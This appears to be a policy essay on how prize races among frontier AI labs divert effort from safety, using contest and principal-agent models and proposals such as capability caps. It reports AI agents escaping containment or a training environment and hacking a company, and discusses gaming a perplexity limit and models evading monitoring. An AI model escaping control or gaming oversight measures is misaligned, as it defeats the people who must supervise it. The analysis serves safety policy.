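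Aaronson argues for taking the 2026 mathematics results seriously by recalling what sceptics used to say. Twenty years ago, he recalls, even his most cautious colleagues would have agreed that events such as AI agents breaking out of containment or AI solving a Millennium Prize problem would be a reason to panic. Both have now happened, and he thinks honest sceptics should change their minds instead of choosing a new test. Famous problems have the advantage that people can commit in advance to what a solution would mean, which is harder with a gradual rise in benchmark scores. But his examples also include agents escaping their restrictions, so his alarm is not a response to mathematics alone.

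In October, after OpenAI's mass release of proofs, Aaronson urged mathematicians and computer scientists to put pressure on AI companies. He considered the companies' behaviour towards mathematics much less important than pacing AI progress, solving alignment and "preventing a catastrophe for our whole civilization". He was pleased that his colleagues were increasingly doing this. His account is evidence that the results made his profession more interested in safety, but he already worked on the subject and had announced a new course on alignment theory before the release.

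The Fields medallists' declaration, in the text that Tao published, is about the goals of companies and the purpose of intellectual work. It describes the conflict between AI companies and mathematicians as part of "broader alignment issues" that affect other professions and society as a whole. It does not discuss whether anyone could control a powerful model, so the medallists' signatures are not evidence of concern about safety in that sense.

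It is hard to tell how the Navier–Stokes proof affected public concern because other events in September came so close to it. OpenAI announced the proof on 8 September. The next day Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over the risk that AI could cause human extinction, and his post about it spread widely. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) attributes the subsequent surge of attention to Coxon's resignation and to calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies. Also on 9 September, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation added the safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, connects the timing of his appointment to the uproar after OpenAI's models hacked the start-up Hugging Face in July. The foundation also had a legal deadline in October for adding a director of this kind. The proof may have made people more willing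 to listen, but these accounts give it no direct role.

Researchers inside the labs have since pushed for more attention to safety. They have bargaining power partly because companies compete for the talent they need to reach headline milestones. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that some top researchers have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that an OpenAI investor thinks chief executives must take safety seriously to keep them. Employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting it. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. More than 1,000 people signed a petition for "pacing the frontier". But the researchers' influence has limits, and on 1 October OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

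Mathematicians who want to work on safety may struggle to find suitable problems. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an online discussion, one participant recalled that between about 2012 and 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early safety organisation in California, described alignment as more of a mathematics problem than a programming one. The institute tried to divide the subject into pieces that mathematicians would enjoy, but later mostly gave up on finishing this work in time. The participant no longer knew which of the problems were still open and worth solving, and suggested that someone write them up for mathematicians.

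## How rewards at frontier labs produce races, and how they could be changed

Nobody has documented a frontier lab taking people or computers away from safety work to win a medal, but economic theory gives good reasons to expect it. Very few people can judge whether a lab would keep control of its next model, whereas anyone can see that a model scored 35 points at the Olympiad.

### When only one task has a score

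Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. One of their examples is the argument over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the narrow skills that the exam tests.

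In the model, a worker divides time between tasks and cares only about pay and the total amount of work. People enjoy working up to a point, so they do some work even for a fixed wage. Suppose an AI researcher will happily work 40 hours a week for a salary, and the lab wants 20 hours on a contest and 20 on safety. The researcher doesn't mind how the hours are divided, so they follow the manager's request. Then the lab adds a small bonus for contest points. An hour on the contest now pays more than an hour on safety, so the researcher spends all 40 hours on the contest. The lab can't restore the balance with a bonus for safety, because it has no way to score safety work.

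Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder whose customer can measure punctuality but not attention to detail. They prove that if the job is worthless without attention to detail, the customer does best to pay no bonus.

Real researchers are less motivated by money than this. Many people in safety took the job because they worry about AI, and a small bonus would not change what they work on. Work on one task may also help with the other, in which case, under the paper's formula, the measured task should get a larger reward. For example, training models from human preferences began as safety research and made chatbots more useful. But when two tasks compete for researchers' time, the reward for one should be weaker the harder the other is to measure.

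### Two labs and one prize

A whole lab faces a similar choice, because investors, customers and recruits reward what they can see. Suppose two labs each have 100 units of staff and computing power to split between a demonstration and safety. The demonstration brings a prize worth *V* in publicity, money and recruits, and the labs share it in proportion to their effort. Each unit of safety is worth *b* to the lab that pays for it. If the labs spend *x*₁ and *x*₂ on the demonstration, the first lab gets

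*V* × *x*₁ / (*x*₁ + *x*₂) + *b* × (100 − *x*₁)

The first lab keeps adding effort until the gain in prize from one more unit equals the loss in safety, that is, when *V* × *x*₂ / (*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = *b*. The labs are identical, so both spend the same amount *x*, and the condition becomes *V*/(4*x*) = *b*. Each lab therefore spends *V*/(4*b*) on the demonstration, up to its limit of 100.

| Prize *V* | Value of safety *b* | Spent on the demonstration | Left for safety |
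|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 400 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 200 | 2 | 25 | 75 |

Doubling the prize eliminates safety work, although safety is worth exactly as much as before.

Both labs would be better off if they raced less. With a prize of 200 and *b* = 1, they split the prize equally whether each spends 50 units or 10, but at 10 they keep far more for safety. But if both agree to spend 10, each can gain by spending more.

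| Spending on the demonstration | First lab gets | Second lab gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both spend 50 | 150 | 150 |
| Both spend 10 | 190 | 190 |
| First spends 10, second spends 35 | 134 | 221 |

A lab that holds back alone ends up worse off than it would in an open race. The 1,386 AI lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describe the same problem. They write that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together.

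The model leaves out some things that would make a race less harmful. It assumes a fixed budget, whereas a real lab can use a medal to raise money and then spend that money on safety. It also assumes that the demonstration has no value of its own, which is roughly true of chess and plainly false of AlphaFold. But the model also leaves out the harm an accident could do to many people outside the lab, because *b* covers only what safety is worth to the lab itself. A lab that counts only its own losses will spend too little on safety.

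Sharing the prize is more realistic than giving it all to the winner, at least in science. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that structural biologists who lost a race to publish got less attention than the winners but were only 2.6% less likely to publish.

### When the winner may cause a disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

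Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. In return, it adds a risk of ε in the one race out of *n* that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1 each choose *s* = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity removes the risk completely.

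The table gives the chance of disaster at full enmity, calculated from the paper's formulas for all three cases. A higher *μ* means that ability matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| Teams | *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

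Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak, or knows a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. But when enmity and *μ* are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Adding teams can also lower the risk if *μ* is high and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then unlikely to be one of the weak teams that cut corners.

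A milestone demonstration shows rivals how capable a lab is, which in this model could make the race more dangerous even if the demonstration cost nothing to stage. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, which began after a rumour of someone else's success, shows how quickly a lab can react to such news. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

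The model assumes that one lab wins and that a mistake by the winner would be catastrophic. Nobody has tested it against the behaviour of real labs. It fits the race for the most capable AI much better than a race for a medal, because a lab that rushes its Olympiad entry risks only a bad proof.

### Priority races in structural biology

There is good evidence from outside AI that racing makes work worse. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied the public archive of protein structures. The archive shows when teams were working on the same protein at once, and it includes objective measures of quality, such as resolution, the finest detail that the experimental data can distinguish.

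To estimate how important each protein had looked before anyone started work on it, Hill and Stein predicted its citations from facts available at the time, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th.

The important proteins were 4 percentage points (60%) more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished their structures more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations worse. If quality follows a bell curve, a structure that far below average is worse than about three quarters of the others.

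To test whether important proteins are simply harder to work on, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, whose publicly funded scientists have the job of depositing a wide variety of structures. Only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's, so they have less reason to race. If difficulty explained why important structures are worse, quality should have fallen just as much with importance in these groups. It fell less, as we would expect if competition is a cause.

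A survey experiment supports the same conclusion. Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition researchers from several fields expected on a project. Those who expected more competition worked faster and made fewer quality checks.

Later teams produced better versions of most of the rushed structures, but improving one nearly always takes a new experiment. The first teams could have done this work properly by waiting a little. Hill and Stein estimate that the improvements, at $120,000 each, have cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion with a wider range of prices.

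Rushed safety testing could do more harm, because a lab that finds a fault after releasing a model cannot undo the damage already done. It would also be harder to detect, because no archive scores the quality of safety tests the way this one scores structures. An AI lab that ran fewer checks might therefore look the same from outside as one that ran them all.

### Announcement rules and outside advisers

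In the contest formula, labs race less if the prize shrinks or safety becomes more valuable to them. A rule can also directly limit what they put into the race.

The simplest way to reduce the reward for winning a race is to stop giving most of the credit to whoever announces first. Contest organisers can set a single date for all companies to announce results. In 2025 the Mathematical Olympiad made only an informal request about timing, and OpenAI announced its result two days before Google DeepMind. A binding date, with official marks only for companies that respect it, would have prevented the early announcement but not the "mad dash" beforehand, because the labs would still have wanted a gold medal by July.

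Open problems have no organiser to set a date. Mathematicians could instead agree to give equal credit to any independent solution that appears within, say, six months of the first. Buckmaster and Alpöge could then have finished a readable version of their Euler proof without losing credit for it. Hill and Stein's results suggest that some researchers would use the extra time to check their work.

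The main objection is that newspapers and investors give their attention to the first announcement, whatever a professional society of mathematicians decides afterwards. A grace period would also require someone to establish that the second solution was independent. The Navier–Stokes dispute shows how hard that is when one side's evidence is 2.7 million private messages between AI agents.

Outside advisers can also reduce the value of a headline by getting labs to publish information that makes it less impressive. After the mathematicians' advisory group asked companies to report failures as well as successes, OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried, which showed that its hundreds of solutions amounted to a 9% success rate. But it ignored the group's request to stop testing advanced problems on private models. Advisers can't force labs to comply, and their names may make a release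 look better supervised than it was.

### Tests with capped computing or a fixed set of problems

Changing the test can change what a lab has to do to win, even if winning remains just as valuable. McCarthy wrote in *AI as Sport* that he wanted chess tournaments with severe limits on computation. Epoch AI's benchmark of Erdős problems applies the idea to mathematics by limiting every system to $300 per problem, so a lab can't win by running ten thousand agents for several days.

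A lab can still win by spending far more on training beforehand. Preventing this would require capping training as well, but outsiders cannot check a training budget without access to the lab's records.

A fixed set of problems deals with selective reporting. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes one such set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which is a curated list of unsolved questions. Epoch AI relied on mathematicians, most notably an editorial board, to sort them by significance. It hopes the list will supply "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's achievements. Readers can't tell how many problems a company tried when it announces solutions to five it chose itself, but if a model solves five on a list of fifty, they can see that it failed on the other forty-five.

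The list may also help show whether AI can develop new theory, which a count of solutions can't measure. In July 2026 Epoch AI judged that even the most impressive AI results in mathematics had applied known techniques. It expects mathematicians to study the solutions afterwards and work out whether any problem on the list required new theory. That question is closer to what the Fields medallists care about than a score is.

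However, a prominent list also gives labs a new target. It makes the winner easier to identify, which could make winning more valuable, and labs may neglect good problems that the editors left out. The list also does not address the medallists' complaint that companies are using up problems mathematicians need. Fixed sets are worth having because they improve the evidence, but they are unlikely to slow a race.

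### Reserving resources for safety

A lab can protect safety work directly by reserving a minimum amount for it that can't be spent on the contest. In the example with a prize of 400, both labs put everything into the demonstration and each gets 200. If a rule makes both keep 50 units for safety, they still split the prize equally, and each gets 250 in total. Each lab should therefore want such a rule, provided it also binds its rival.

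OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power to the Superalignment team failed partly because nobody had defined it or checked it. A pledge that outsiders could enforce would have to specify the total from which the percentage is calculated, the period it covers, and the projects that count.

Anthropic has begun to publish figures of the right kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company allocates computing power, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its AI agents. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require evaluators with this kind of access at every frontier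 company.

Even then, a lab can hold back a lot, as an early example shows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster.

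That is a respectable reason if Armstrong and colleagues are right about the dangers of shared information. It also means readers have to trust METR's judgement, which they can't check. A safety budget should be easier to audit than the speed of research, because disclosing a total number of chip-hours reveals little about methods.

Relabelling is the bigger problem. South Korean ministries called existing projects AI when money became available for AI, and a lab required to use a fifth of its computing power for safety could count work that mainly makes its products more pleasant to use as safety work. An auditor would have to check what the projects do as well as add up the computing hours.

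### Pay and promotion

Labs could also change what they reward internally. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest either paying no bonus for the visible task or giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with strong incentives only for the first worker. A lab might pay a contest team for results and give its safety researchers secure salaries and promotions that do not depend on public scores.

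This theory favours separate safety teams over OpenAI's recent merger of safety and research under one executive. But it is about how a person divides effort, and Superalignment's researchers stayed on safety work. By their account, they couldn't get the computing power they needed. A separate safety team therefore also needs its own budget.

The structural genomics groups are the best evidence that employment terms affect how scientists work. Their scientists did the same kind of experiments as their university colleagues, had less to gain from publishing first, and did more careful work on the proteins that mattered most. They may also have differed in temperament, since scientists who enjoy a race would probably look for jobs elsewhere.

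It is harder to decide whom to promote when their work has no score. Senior researchers can judge such work, but when DARPA's managers tried that in the 1980s, they ended up relying on how nervous the speakers looked. A lab that promotes on judgement alone may reward whoever presents well. It might do better to ask specific questions, such as whether a researcher found a fault that delayed a release, and to have people outside the product team answer them.

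A safety researcher with a large shareholding also gets richer whenever a demonstration raises the company's value, however their salary is set. Labs could pay safety staff more in cash and less in shares, but they might then lose them to a rival that offers shares.

### Safety prizes and safetywashing

If prizes cause races, a different prize might start a race in a better direction. Amodei has long hoped for a race like this, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety.

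The contest model shows how this could work. If the demonstration prize stays at 200 and *b* at 1, but the labs also share a safety prize of 200 in proportion to their safety effort, each lab chooses *x* so that 50/*x* equals 1 + 50/(100 − *x*). Its spending on the demonstration then falls from 50 units to about 29.

That assumes the judges can recognise safety effort. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. They used standard tests to give many language models a capability score, then compared it with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Results on many of the safety benchmarks, including well-known tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge, correlated closely with general capability. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety, which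 the paper calls safetywashing.

A safety prize based on such a benchmark would be worse than no prize. If the safety score depends entirely on general capability, and effort on the demonstration is what raises capability, the second prize of 200 adds to the first. The labs then compete for 400 and spend all 100 units on the demonstration.

*Safetywashing* also found some safety benchmarks on which scores barely correlated with capability, and tests of dangerous knowledge on which more capable models did worse. Judges could restrict a prize to measures like these. They could also train a model to misbehave in a way known only to them and pay the team that finds the flaw, much as the Superalignment team planned to test its own methods. More capable models would probably help with the search, but competitors would at least be practising something safety researchers need to do.

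### The delays of autumn 2026

Between September and November, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work on their most capable models. These decisions were about the general race for better models, where a lab can gain far more than the publicity from a medal.

OpenAI acted first. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an agent broke out of a closed training environment. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", as one would expect when a lab slows down alone.

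On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter post *AI* that this wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Parekh also cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. Investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

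The delay may also affect the race less than its length suggests, because the company can use what it learns during the wait in its next training run. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants AI research to pause as soon as possible (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

### A ceiling on capability

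On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* to limit how capable any lab's AI could become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

A cap that binds every lab addresses the weakness of acting alone. In the contest with a prize of 200, a cap of 10 units on the demonstration raises each lab's outcome from 150 to 190. A purely self-interested lab could support the cap if it trusts the other to comply.

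Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the yardstick, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually come next. Their geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity for every lab's models.

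Labs measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Its advantage is that it is a single number every lab already records, usually as its logarithm, called "loss".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the idea, publishes Anthropic's own figures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes these drawbacks.

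One problem with a limit on loss is that loss doesn't measure the capability that reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also considers loss easy to game. A lab could change its training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives a probability of zero to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that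 trick at once, but might miss a subtler one or be unable to tell whether an unusual training method was meant to game the measure.

By Goodhart's law, a limit on measured performance gives labs a reason to make their models look worse than they are, just as competing on a benchmark gives them a reason to make the models look better.

The last drawback is another case of the unmeasured task problem. If a rule limits only pretraining, labs will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

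Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms and still support the limit. They expect people to notice flagrant gaming and improve the rule, and they see gaps in its coverage as a reason to add further limits. They worry more that labs would keep discovering better training methods that go unused under the limit, and that a lab that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then advance very fast. They think this would make the limit worse than no limit only if the later burst of progress did more harm than the extra time did good. They would also restrict research on training methods, and they want an independent third party to judge compliance.

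OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it, what would happen to a lab that broke it, or how to include labs that do not want to join. Suppose that in the contest model, with a prize of 200 and *b* = 1, two labs cap themselves at 10 units each and a third stays outside. The outsider spends about 43 units and takes 68% of the prize. The two capped labs get 122 each, almost the same as in an open race among three. They do spend 90 units each on safety instead of 56, but the outsider gets 194, so it has no reason to join them.

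Lifland considers China the most important outsider. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement.
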